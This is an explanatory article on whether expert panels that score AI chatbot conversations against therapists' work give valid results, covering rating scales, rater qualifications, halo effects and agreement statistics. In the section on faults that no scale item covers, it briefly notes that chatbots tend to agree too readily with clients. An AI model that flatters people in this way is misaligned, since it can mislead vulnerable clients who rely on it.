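# The validity of expert panels that compare AI conversations with the work of human professionals

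## What is an expert panel comparison, and what must hold for its result to be valid?

In an expert panel comparison, practising professionals read and score work by an AI model alongside work by members of their own profession. Researchers use this design when no answer key exists. Nobody can look up the right reply to a client in distress, for example, so researchers rely on the judgement of people who do the job. The professionals who score the work are called raters, and together they form the expert panel. The human work they score is called the human baseline. Most studies of this kind come from mental health and medicine, with some from law, teaching and office work.

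Since 2025 such scores have supported some large claims. In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (PLOS Mental Health, February 2025), ChatGPT's replies to short written cases scored higher than therapists' replies, although the raters were members of the public, not experts. *GDPval* (OpenAI, 2025) applied the panel design to office work and reported how often experts preferred a model's output to a professional's. In March 2026 Limbic issued a press release titled *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. The headline is based on the scores that 22 clinicians gave to anonymised transcripts in a trial by Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. A health service deciding whether to buy such a system will read the headline as a claim about therapy,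 but the clinicians scored transcripts, and inferring the claim from their scores requires several further assumptions.

### How a panel study runs

The parts of an expert panel comparison are easiest to see in a small study. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5* (Acevedo, Aneja and colleagues, 2025) compared one chatbot session with one human session. ChatGPT had already reached version 5 when Gratzer discussed the paper for readers in psychiatry in *From the Editor*, so the result provides little evidence about current systems, but researchers still use the design.

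Researchers first choose the cases. Many panels use vignettes, which are short written cases or messages that the human and the model each respond to, usually once. Acevedo and colleagues instead wrote one clinical scenario and had someone play the patient in a full session with the human and another with the model.

Next, the researchers collect the responses. According to Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025), a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each spent 45 minutes with the same patient. The psychiatrist was experienced in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment aimed at unhelpful thoughts and habits, and used Zoom's chat without sound or video. Response conditions are the time, length, medium, information, tools and incentives under which someone produces a response. Here the two sides shared at least the scenario, the patient,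 the duration and the typed medium.

Researchers then blind the raters, which means removing names and other identifying marks so that the raters do not know whether a person or a model wrote the text. Acevedo and colleagues also did not tell the raters that the study involved AI, but some still commented that the therapist sounded like an AI program.

Panels usually score with a rubric, a written list of criteria or scale descriptions. The rubric here was the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), an 11-item observer scale of skill in CBT that runs from 0 to 66. Other panels compare outputs directly. The experts in *GDPval* received a request with its reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour per comparison on average.

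It also matters who the raters are. Acevedo and colleagues sent their survey to 208 mental health professionals and trainees, and 75 completed it. According to Gratzer, 72% of the respondents were medical or allied health students and 3%, or about two people, were psychiatrists. Calling this group an "expert panel" overstates its expertise. Readers can judge a panel's expertise only if the researchers report who was on it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, developers must report at least the graders' qualifications and affiliations. Full compliance also requires them to report the number of graders and how they recruited them.

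The researchers then combine the scores into an average, a win rate or, in this case, the share of raters who gave a certain mark. Of the 75 raters, 43% called the human therapist, a psychiatrist, very skillful, and 16% said the same of ChatGPT. For setting an agenda for the session, 52% gave the psychiatrist the top mark and 28% gave it to ChatGPT. For eliciting feedback from the patient, the shares were 29% and 9%. For guided discovery, which means helping patients learn about themselves by examining their own experience, they were 24% and 12%.

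Finally, the wording of a conclusion can quickly stray from the results. Acevedo and colleagues reported that the model did about as well as the human at understanding the patient's internal reality. The shares giving top marks were 36% and 19%, a wider gap than the one on guided discovery, which they counted in the human's favour. They probably called the performances similar because the gap missed their strict threshold for statistical significance, but missing it is not evidence of similarity. The American Psychiatric Association's press release, *New Research* (2025), strayed further. It described the single psychiatrist as "human therapists" and presented the 29% who gave top marks for eliciting feedback as the share who found human therapists highly effective overall.

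### Many raters, two transcripts

If Acevedo and colleagues had recruited 7,500 raters instead of 75, they would know almost exactly how people of this kind judge these two transcripts. But they would have learned nothing more about therapists or chatbots in general, because the study would still contain only one psychiatrist, one patient and one session on each side.

Acevedo and colleagues had one item per side. Biologists who play recorded calls to wild primates can face the same problem. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to such experiments, describes a case in which 40 animals each hear the same two recordings, one for each type of call. The results hold only for those two recordings, since the animals may be reacting to an oddity in one of them, so the guide advises using a fresh recording in every trial. Psychologists discuss this issue as stimulus sampling. *Indirect and Unconscious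 Deception Detection* criticizes lie-detection research for recruiting many judges but giving them only 8 or 10 statements to judge. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* argues that most researchers would distrust a brain-scanning study that compared five varied subjects with five others, yet many accept equally small samples of stimuli.

This worry is practical because both therapists and chatbots vary. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* cites a meta-analysis in which differences between therapists accounted for 5% of the variability in patients' outcomes, and warns that one treatment may outperform another because of the therapists who delivered it. That effect is modest, but a study with only one therapist cannot average it out.

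For *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, the psychologist Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues gave 65 young adults one CBT session each with the same chatbot, and trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the scale that Acevedo's raters used. Dolan (2026) reported in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the chatbot reached the usual threshold for competence in 30 of the 65 sessions. A panel given one transcript at random from that set would have seen a competent session slightly less than half the time. Seventy-five raters would have scored that transcript precisely, but their scores would not have shown whether it was typical of the chatbot.

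Acevedo and colleagues caution that their findings about "this specific implementation of AI" do not extend to all AI-based therapy. The same caution applies to the psychiatrist. Seven per cent of the raters thought that this psychiatrist had kept too rigidly to the agenda, and another psychiatrist, or the same one on another day, might have scored higher or lower. The data show only that these raters, most of them students, found one session by this psychiatrist more skilful than one session by this AI. The researchers could have better supported a claim about therapists and chatbots in general by spreading the same effort over more transcripts. Seventy-five people reading two transcripts each make 150 readings, enough for three readings each of 50 transcripts from different therapists, patients and runs of the model.

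### Reliability and validity

A larger sample of transcripts would not settle what the scores mean. Scores are reliable if different raters, or the same rater a week later, give the same material much the same score. They are valid if they justify the conclusion that people draw from them.

Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for teachers in the health professions, describe a hypothetical suturing test that actually measures sterile technique and ignores the stitches. Two examiners could still agree on every candidate's mark. Senior doctors would outscore students, as expected on a suturing test, because they are better at both skills. The test would appear valid even though it didn't measure suturing. A panel could go wrong in the same way if its members were asked to judge therapeutic skill but all responded to fluent, well-organised prose.

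The suturing test lacks construct validity, which a score has when it measures the quality its users claim it measures. A score has criterion validity when it predicts an outcome that matters in its own right, such as a patient's recovery. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies this idea to AI evaluation, where the outcome is how a system performs in real-world use. A score can have construct validity without criterion validity. For example, a scale might measure very accurately how closely a therapist follows the CBT manual, even if following it more closely does little for the patient.

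A reliable measurement with a strong link to the thing of interest can still be a poor basis for a decision. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. It is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because levels are often high in men without cancer, the test leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome. The test is still useful for monitoring men after treatment. Cook and Hatala therefore attach validity to a particular interpretation or use of a score rather than to the instrument itself.

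Researchers who run panel studies often choose an established scale without questioning its reputation. A scale trusted for rating human therapists needs new evidence of validity before anyone uses it to rank a chatbot against them. Similarly, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that, in trials, evidence that a measure works in one condition does not establish that it measures the same thing in another.

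### From a higher score to a better professional

The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a procedure for examining such claims in educational testing. Researchers write down the conclusion they want, list every inference that leads to it from the raw scores, and look for evidence for each. Cook and Hatala describe four inferences: from a performance to a score, from that score to performance across the whole test, from the test to real life, and from there to a decision. In their example, trainees practise lumbar puncture on a simulator. There was good evidence that raters using the existing checklist agreed with each other, but nobody had directly compared scores on the simulator with performance on real patients. In *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*, which is about setting up surgical robots, agreement among independent, blinded raters supports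 the inference from one rater's score to another's, but the evidence does not yet justify using the scores to accredit anyone.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the procedure to AI with the formula M ∧ A → I. A measurement M supports an inference I only together with a set of assumptions A, and a more general inference needs more assumptions. One of the paper's cases is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers used for years to test image-recognition systems. When another team rebuilt the collection by the original method, the systems did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. The scores therefore supported claims about which system was better, but gave much weaker support to claims about how good a system was in absolute terms.

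Narrowing the claim can sometimes save a panel study's result in the same way. The parallel is limited, though, because the ImageNet rankings compare computer programs with each other, whereas a panel compares a program with people, who may gain or lose from quite different features of the test.

In a panel comparison, the assumptions between "these raters scored this text higher" and "the model is better at the job" are roughly these:

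1. The scores capture skill at the job, on a scale that fits a chatbot as well as a person.
2. Other qualified professionals would give similar scores, and the panel is large enough to show it.
3. The raters responded to the text and not to a guess about who wrote it. The comments about an AI-sounding therapist put this in some doubt for Acevedo and colleagues.
4. The human and the model faced the same task under comparable response conditions. A shared medium does not settle this, since a psychiatrist who normally talks with patients face to face may do worse by typing.
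5. The cases, the professionals and the model's outputs are a fair sample of the work. With one transcript per side, this is where the Acevedo study gives way.
6. Performance in the test carries over to practice. For vignettes that means from a single written reply to live interaction, a conversation in which the other party answers what the professional or the model has just said. Acevedo and colleagues used live interaction, so for them the remaining step is from an actor to a patient.
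7. Work that raters score higher does clients more good. Their study could not test this, because a role-played patient has no illness to recover from.

Some researchers replace the panel with an automated grader, a language model that applies the rubric or picks the better of two outputs. They must then also assume that the grader's verdicts match those the professionals would have given.

Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing an image from Kane, compare the assumptions behind an inference to the spans of a bridge. If one fails, the inference may fail even if all the others hold, so researchers should test the most doubtful assumption first. Cook and Hatala found that they often test the most convenient one instead. Of the 417 studies of simulation-based assessments they reviewed, 306 compared experts with novices, and 138 of those offered no other evidence of validity. The suturing example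 shows why such comparisons are weak evidence. In panel comparisons, it is convenient to recruit many raters and report how well they agree, and far more expensive to follow clients for months to see whether they recover.

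## What do the experts score, and does the scale fit a chatbot?

Researchers mostly have raters judge transcripts in one of four formats: ratings of general qualities on several points, an established professional scale, a forced choice between two responses, or a list of yes/no criteria. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 language-processing papers in which people judged longer machine-written texts, and found that no format dominated. Yes/no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons and Likert scales (ordered points, such as "disagree" to "agree") in 22% each, and other numeric scales in 21%.

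### Four scoring formats

Multi-point ratings are the easiest to set up. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) asked raters to judge statements such as "This response is encouraging and supportive" on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Raters can answer such items in seconds without training, and the ratings show how good each response is as well as which of two is better.

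The scale is weak because nobody has defined what a 3 for supportiveness means. Young and Beck (1980), in *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*, complained that the most critical raters gave a 1 to any therapist they found "unsatisfactory", while the most generous gave a 5 to one who had merely "tried hard". Averaging can make matters worse. According to *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Likert ratings can provably reverse the rater's true preference in certain cases. Suppose a chatbot's three replies score 5, 5 and 1, and a therapist's all score 3. The chatbot has the higher average, 3.7 against 3. But if the 1 went to a reply that could endanger the client, the same rater may well prefer the therapist.

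An established professional scale describes its points in words. On the agenda item of the CTRS, for example, a therapist who sets no agenda gets 0, and one who agrees specific target problems with the patient gets 4. With such a scale, researchers can compare a chatbot's score with decades of scores for human therapists. Dolan reported that Herbener studied full chatbot sessions partly because of the lack of standardised measures. However, these scales need trained raters and whole sessions, and they are usually designed for one school of therapy.

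In a forced choice, the rater sees two responses and answers a question such as "Which of these would you rather send to this client?" A harsh rater and a generous one can choose the same response even if they would score it differently. But the choice doesn't show whether either response is good, and how often a system is preferred depends on what it is compared with. Limbic reported that clinicians preferred its AI agents 82.7% of the time, but the comparison was with language models that lacked the company's added software. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the agents are better than therapists. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) add in *TherapyGym* that preference labels are hard to interpret and cover few of the things clinicians care about.

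Yes/no criteria give raters the least room to apply their own standards. In *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (Miller, 2022), for example, raters record whether the therapist conducted a mood check. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) used a psychosis treatment scale with 60 yes/no items. The scale has a separate code for steps that the therapist was right to leave out, and these count as correct.

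A yes-or-no checklist doesn't measure how well each step is done, because a mechanical mood check and a sensitive one both earn a yes. Miller addresses this by letting ticks earn at most 2 of the 3 points on an item. To earn the third point on agenda-setting, the therapist must also have prioritised what mattered to the client and kept to the agenda. Without a similar requirement for quality, a checklist may favour a chatbot that covers every step, even if it does none of them well.

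### The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

The CTRS deserves a closer look because so many claims about AI therapists depend on it. On the form, the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), raters score 11 items from 0 to 6. Six cover general therapeutic skills:

- agenda
- feedback
- understanding
- interpersonal effectiveness
- collaboration
- pacing and efficient use of time

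The other five cover CBT itself:

- guided discovery
- focusing on key cognitions or behaviours
- strategy for change
- application of cognitive-behavioural techniques
- homework

Each item has written descriptions for 0, 2, 4 and 6, and raters use the odd numbers for cases in between. For instance, a vague or incomplete agenda gets a 2, while a 6 requires an agenda that suits the available time, with priorities that the therapist then follows. Under the form's instructions, raters score strategy and technique without considering whether the patient changed. A high total therefore describes what the therapist did and doesn't show whether it helped.

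Researchers usually treat a total of 40 as competent, which is an average of 3.6 per item, between "satisfactory" and "good". Many working therapists score lower. Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Structure of Competence*, analysed 1,264 sessions by 413 community therapists who were learning CBT in a large public programme. The average total was 31 overall, about 20 before training and 39 at a follow-up six months after it. Becker-Haimes, Mandell and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Nudges to Enhance Fidelity in Telehealth Sessions (BENEFITS)*, report a programme average of 41.2 at the end of training, just above the threshold for certification. A chatbot that scored 30 would comfortably beat these therapists' average from before training but not their average afterwards, so a claim that a chatbot outscored therapists means little unless readers know which therapists it was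 compared with.

Goldberg and colleagues also found that differences between therapists accounted for only 12% of the variation in total scores. They suggest that competence may belong to particular sessions rather than particular therapists. The 12% probably understates the lasting differences between therapists, because the sessions came from before, during and after training, so each therapist's improvement counts as variation within that therapist. Still, a single CTRS score mainly reflects the session that was rated, not the therapist's general competence.

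Even specialists need training to use the scale. The 31 raters in Goldberg's data were doctoral-level experts in cognitive therapy. They studied the manual and a supplementary guide, then had to pass a test on five consecutive recordings. For each recording, they had to score every item within one point of the reference score and agree on whether the total reached 40. Afterwards they met regularly to score the same recording and discuss their reasons, to keep their standards consistent. Students made up most of Acevedo's panel, and their CTRS scores are not equivalent to those from Goldberg's raters, although both groups used the same scale.

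"CTRS" scores do not all come from the same form. *Manual of the Revised Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS-R)* (James, Blackburn and Reichelt, 2001) describes a British version with 12 items. Miller's version has 11 items scored from 0 to 3 and a pass mark of 22 out of 33. *DMT-CBT* (2026), a paper on a counselling model, uses only six of the original items, on the grounds that these can be reliably observed in generated dialogue. The maximum score on six items is 36, so the threshold of 40 no longer applies.

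Leaving items out of the scale can also raise a chatbot's average score. *DMT-CBT* dropped the items on agenda, feedback, pacing, technique and homework. Huang and colleagues had clinicians score a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the scale, converted to run from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.04 for agenda, 0.16 for feedback and 0.17 for pacing, but 0.26 for understanding and 0.38 for interpersonal effectiveness. Its average would probably have been higher without the items on structure. This is only one weak model, but its scores are a reason to check which items a paper left out.

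### From recorded sessions to typed chats

The CTRS form has a tick-box for transcripts, alongside videotape, audiotape and live observation, so the scale allows scoring from text. But Young and Beck wrote the descriptions for therapists in a room with a patient. They expected warmth to show in tone of voice and eye contact as well as in words, and their description of a 6 for understanding includes non-verbal responses. In Miller's version, a top mark for understanding requires gestures, tone and body language throughout the session.

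Raters who took this literally could never give a typed chat full marks. In practice they have to judge warmth by the wording alone, which probably helps the chatbot when the human side is a transcript of speech. The transcript loses some of the therapist's warmth because it leaves out their voice, but it keeps everything the chatbot wrote. If both sides type, nothing is lost in transcription, but the therapist has to work without part of their usual skill.

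The scale is also hard to apply to a single short conversation. The pacing item scores how well the therapist uses a limited hour. Huang and colleagues applied the scale to chats of ten turns, five from each side, which they equate with 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. Under Miller's rubric, a session of that length could earn at most 1 of 3 points for pacing, because one of the two pacing criteria is a session of 40 to 60 minutes. Other items assume a course of treatment. To earn a 4 for homework on the original form, a therapist must have reviewed the previous homework, and in a one-off session with a stranger there is none.

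The form's instructions require raters to score every item and to use a general scale from "poor" to "excellent" when the descriptions do not fit. Raters may have to do this often with chatbot transcripts, and each time they are using the kind of loose multi-point rating that the scale was meant to replace. If the descriptions fit the chatbot and human transcripts equally badly, a comparison between the two may still be valid. Comparing scores with the threshold of 40 is harder to defend, because researchers set it for ordinary therapy sessions.

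### Faults that have no item

A scale for human therapists covers the mistakes that human therapists tend to make. For example, the lowest marks for guided discovery go to therapists who lecture, debate or cross-examine. Chatbots often make the opposite mistake and agree too readily with the client. No CTRS item covers excessive agreement. A rater could mark it down indirectly, since a chatbot that only agrees will not help the client see new perspectives. But the same habit can look like warmth and rapport, which earn points under interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration.

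Huang and colleagues recognised part of this problem and added four yes/no flags for unsafe behaviour. Raters recorded whether the chatbot gave medical opinions or recommended medication, and whether it failed to address a crisis, abuse or the client's difficulty in functioning. The flags are a sensible addition, but none covers excessive agreement or invented facts.

Keeping flags for serious failures separate from the total also matters, because the CTRS total is a plain sum. A session with ten perfect items and a zero on the eleventh scores 60 out of 66, so a therapist who missed a suicide threat but otherwise handled the hour well could pass. Human services have supervisors and licensing boards to deal with such failures, but a panel that scores anonymous transcripts can record them only on its scoring form.

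Developers can also train a model on the scale. Huang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for higher scores from an automated grader, and its average score from human raters rose from 0.15 to 0.57. Clinicians could see the improvement, so the model had not just learned to exploit the automated grader. But once a model has trained on a list of skills, its score on that list is weaker evidence about skills the list leaves out.

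### Halo effects

Even when the items are well chosen, a rater's scores on them may all reflect a single overall impression. Young and Beck called this halo effect the most serious problem they had observed in raters. They thought that few therapists were uniformly good or bad, and advised raters to list strengths and weaknesses as they listened instead of settling on a general verdict.

Correlations between items can suggest whether raters judge each skill separately or score from one overall impression. Separate judgments should give some sessions a high score on homework and a low one on understanding, whereas a single impression would make the items rise and fall together. Goldberg and colleagues report an internal consistency (alpha) of 0.94 for the 11 items. For k items with an average correlation r, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so an alpha of 0.94 implies an average correlation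 of about 0.6 between any two items. Researchers often present a high alpha as a strength, which it is for a test of a single ability, but on a scale meant to separate strengths from weaknesses, it can mean that raters are not judging the skills separately.

This doesn't prove a halo effect, because the skills may really go together, and training in this programme would have raised most of them at once. Goldberg and colleagues also found evidence that their raters did tell skills apart. Within each therapist's sessions, a model with three clusters of scores (structure, CBT technique and the relationship with the client) fitted better than a model with one. But a single general factor was enough to account for the differences between therapists.

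Because only one person rated each session, these data cannot separate a halo effect from real skill. A panel study could separate them by having different raters score different items. If agenda and empathy scores correlate strongly when one person gives both, but weakly when two people give one each, the difference is largely a halo effect.

When experts compare AI with human professionals, polished prose or a suspicion that a machine wrote the text may shape their overall impression and so shift their scores for empathy, clarity and professionalism together. A paper that reports a win on five qualities may therefore have only one finding.

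### Professionals and the public on the same answers

Wang and colleagues asked 150 members of the US public, recruited online, and 23 licensed therapists to rate answers to mental health questions. Almost half of the therapists had more than ten years' experience. The questions came from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists reply to people's posts. The researchers drew 90 questions from 845 that had replies, and paired one therapist's answer to each with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, using each model for 30 questions. The models were given only the question. Each person judged three pairs, one for each model, without being told that AI was involved. Everyone rated whether an answer was clear, answered the question, was supportive and was respectful, and whether they liked it overall. The therapists also rated whether it was acceptable from a professional perspective.

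The public scored all three models above the therapists on every quality, by margins far too consistent to be chance. Therapists who acted as raters also favoured the models in all 18 of their comparisons (three models, six qualities) at the usual significance level of 0.05, but these results are less secure. When researchers run many tests, some will pass by luck, so they often set a stricter threshold. Only three of the 18 results, all for Gemini, meet the 0.001 threshold that Wang and colleagues used for this purpose. Eight meet the threshold of about 0.0028 given by the standard correction for 18 tests. The results for overall liking meet neither threshold for any model. This does not show that the therapists were less impressed than the public, because each of their comparisons involved only about 23 pairs, against 150 for the public.

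Raters found the models' answers clearer than the therapists', even though the therapists' answers were easier to read by a standard readability formula (the paper's abstract reports the readability result backwards). Perhaps the raters meant that the models' longer answers were more complete or better organised. Or they may have rated those answers as clearer because they liked them in general, which would be a halo effect.

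The two groups' similar verdicts are weak evidence that professional raters are unnecessary, because anybody could judge five of the six statements and the therapists had little chance to use their training. The item on professional acceptability came closest to requiring that training, and the therapists favoured the models on that item too. No item covered missed warning signs or unsuitable advice, on which the groups might have disagreed.

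Neither group treated its own scores as a reason to replace therapists. About three quarters of the public said they would rather seek help from a human, and 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a chatbot for the kind of advice given in a therapy session. Those views may be prejudices that better evidence would remove, or the raters may have understood that writing a good forum answer is a small part of a therapist's job. The models date from late 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But people can still like an answer without trusting its source, so ratings alone don't show who should do the work.

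### Who counts as an expert?

An "expert" on a panel may be someone with a licence or someone with years of experience. Neither qualification shows that a person can score a transcript consistently, which is why Goldberg's doctoral-level raters still had to pass a test. Specialty also affects how experts score. A therapist from another tradition may regard a strict agenda as a fault, although it earns points on the CTRS, and a CBT therapist who treats depression may be a poor judge of CBT for psychosis.

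Researchers also need to know that the raters are who they claim to be. Wang and colleagues recruited their therapists through professional mailing lists and personal contacts because public survey platforms could not reliably verify credentials. *CCD-CBT* (2026), another paper on AI counselling, used two licensed CBT practitioners to score its dialogues, recruited through a professional crowdsourcing platform and paid 8 yuan, a little over a dollar, per item. That rate may encourage raters to hurry, though scoring a long conversation carefully takes time. Huang and colleagues also used two licensed practitioners, and trained them on the CTRS before they began, so the preparation behind the two papers' expert scores may differ a good deal.

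Employment by the developer is a separate concern. Limbic's own team of ten PhD researchers led the study behind the company's press release. If raters do not know which transcripts came from their employer's product, a financial tie has less opportunity to affect their scores, but it can still affect the choice of scale, cases and human baseline. A paper should therefore report the financial ties of the study's designers as well as its raters.

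Many papers report much less than this. Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers for 20 details that others would need to repeat the evaluation. The median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20.

| Detail | Share of papers that omitted it |
|---|---|
| Number of texts judged | 15% |
| Number of raters | 23% |
| Any information about the raters' background | 29% |
| Instructions given to raters | about 50% |
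| Agreement between raters | 54% |
| Recruitment platform | 65% |
| Payment | 71% |

Among papers that described their raters, half reported using domain experts, 31% students and 13% the papers' own authors. Mei and colleagues accepted the label "expert" wherever a paper used it. Only a quarter of all the papers cited earlier research to justify their choice of qualities to score.

Most of these papers concern tasks such as summarising text or writing stories, and medical journals may enforce better reporting. In a trial round, the junior coders also matched the lead authors on only 81% of yes/no questions. But the coders gave credit for even a minimal mention of a detail, so the table probably overstates the share of papers that describe their raters well enough for a reader to judge their expertise.

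## Do the experts agree with one another, and how many are needed?

More than half of the papers that Mei and colleagues checked gave no figure for agreement between raters. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at 14 studies in which experts judged answers to clinical questions, and only four reported such a figure. Without it, readers cannot interpret an average. A mean score of 4 could come from three raters who all gave 4, or from two who gave 5 and one who gave 2.

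### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two raters score the same way. It overstates how reliable the raters are, because some of their matches happen by chance. Two people who tossed coins to decide whether each reply was acceptable would agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the observed agreement, and e is the agreement that chance would produce if each rater kept to their usual share of yes and no answers but gave them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

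HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built from health conversations, provides realistic numbers. Physicians read a chatbot's response and mark whether it meets a written criterion. According to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, they marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, so 400 typical cases would look roughly like this:

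| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 263 | 45 |
| First physician: not met | 45 | 47 |

The physicians agree on 263 + 47 = 310 of the 400 cases, or 77.5%. By chance they would agree on 64.6% of cases (0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23). Kappa is therefore (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36.

The drop from 77.5% to 0.36 reflects a real problem, which is that physicians often disagree about failures. When the first physician marks a criterion as met, the second agrees 85% of the time (263 of 308). When the first marks it as not met, the second agrees only 51% of the time (47 of 92), which is close to a coin toss. For a panel meant to catch unsafe replies, this low agreement on failures matters more than the overall 77.5%.

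### Why prevalence matters

Kappa depends heavily on prevalence, here the share of criteria that raters mark as met. In the table, raw agreement stays at 77.5% and only the prevalence changes. The last column shows Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa.

| Criteria marked as met | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 77% | 77.5% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
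| 87% | 77.5% | 0.01 | 0.71 |

AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, as e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "met" marks across the two raters. When raters mark almost everything as met, kappa's e approaches 1, which leaves little room to do better than chance, while AC1's e approaches 0, so AC1 stays close to the raw percentage agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* suggests that kappa starts to mislead when either outcome accounts for more than about 60% of cases. Ratings of modern chatbots will often exceed that share, because most responses meet most criteria.

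*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) gives an extreme example from psychiatric diagnosis. Two clinicians agreed that nine of ten patients did not have paranoid personality disorder and disagreed about the tenth. Their AC1 was 0.89, but their kappa was 0. In small samples, one more disagreement can also change kappa a lot. Another pair assessed 19 patients. Their kappa was 0.64 for histrionic personality disorder, where they disagreed about one patient, and 0.44 for antisocial personality disorder, where they disagreed about two.

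Wongpakaran and colleagues recommend AC1, though Gwet, who invented it, is one of them. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn that researchers cannot compare AC1 with kappa or apply kappa's verbal labels, such as "substantial", to it. Neither number is much use in the example of the ten patients. The kappa of 0 makes the clinicians look incompetent and the AC1 of 0.89 makes them look excellent, but these data cannot show whether they would recognise the disorder, because they never agreed that anyone had it. Readers can see this problem if a paper prints the two-by-two table.

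Reporting both kappa and AC1 can still show whether prevalence explains a low kappa. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians labelled 50 medical answers with a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.50. The gap of only 0.03 suggests that the modest kappa mostly reflects real disagreement, although the paper attributes it partly to prevalence. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.64 across three raters, but this figure is higher because the third rater, the author, agreed with one of the clinicians on 47 of the 50 answers.

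### Krippendorff's alpha and the ICC

In its basic form, kappa treats scores of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as scores of 1 and 5. For scores on a scale, researchers usually report Krippendorff's alpha or an intraclass correlation (ICC).

Alpha is 1 − D(observed) / D(expected), where D(observed) is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and D(expected) is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha works with any number of raters, any type of scale and missing scores. By a common rule, researchers should not rely on data with an alpha below 0.67. A weakness of alpha, as Geijer and colleagues point out, is that it doesn't distinguish random error from a consistent difference between raters.

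The ICC starts from a model of where scores come from. Fang, Hutson and Yu (2025), in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*, write it as

score = overall mean + item + rater + residual

The item term is how good this response is, the rater term is how generous this rater is in general, and the residual is everything else. If σ² stands for the variance of each term, then

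ICC(2,1) = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(residual)]

ICC(2,k) = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + (σ²(rater) + σ²(residual)) / k]

ICC(2,1) is the reliability of one rater's score, and ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average of k raters. The "2" refers to a design in which the same raters score every item and stand in for a wider population of raters. In practice, researchers estimate ICC(2,1) from an analysis of variance:

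ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSR − MSE)/n]

MSB, MSR and MSE are the mean squares for items, raters and residual error, and n is the number of items. Other versions of the ICC ignore differences in how generously raters score, so "an ICC of 0.6" is hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

The ICC has a problem similar to the prevalence problem, because it depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Suppose the rater and residual variances add up to 0.5. If the responses differ a lot in quality, with a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.50. If they are similar, with a variance of 0.1, the ICC is 0.17, even though the raters disagree by the same amount in both cases. So a low ICC can mean that the raters disagree a lot, that the responses hardly differ, or both.

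### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed tests of expert agreement in mental health. The researchers wrote prompts covering ten risks, including suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, substance use and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and varied how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 produced 90 responses each. Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. They then scored all 360 responses on eight factors from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote each one.

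| Factor | ICC(2,1) | ICC(2,3) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
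| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

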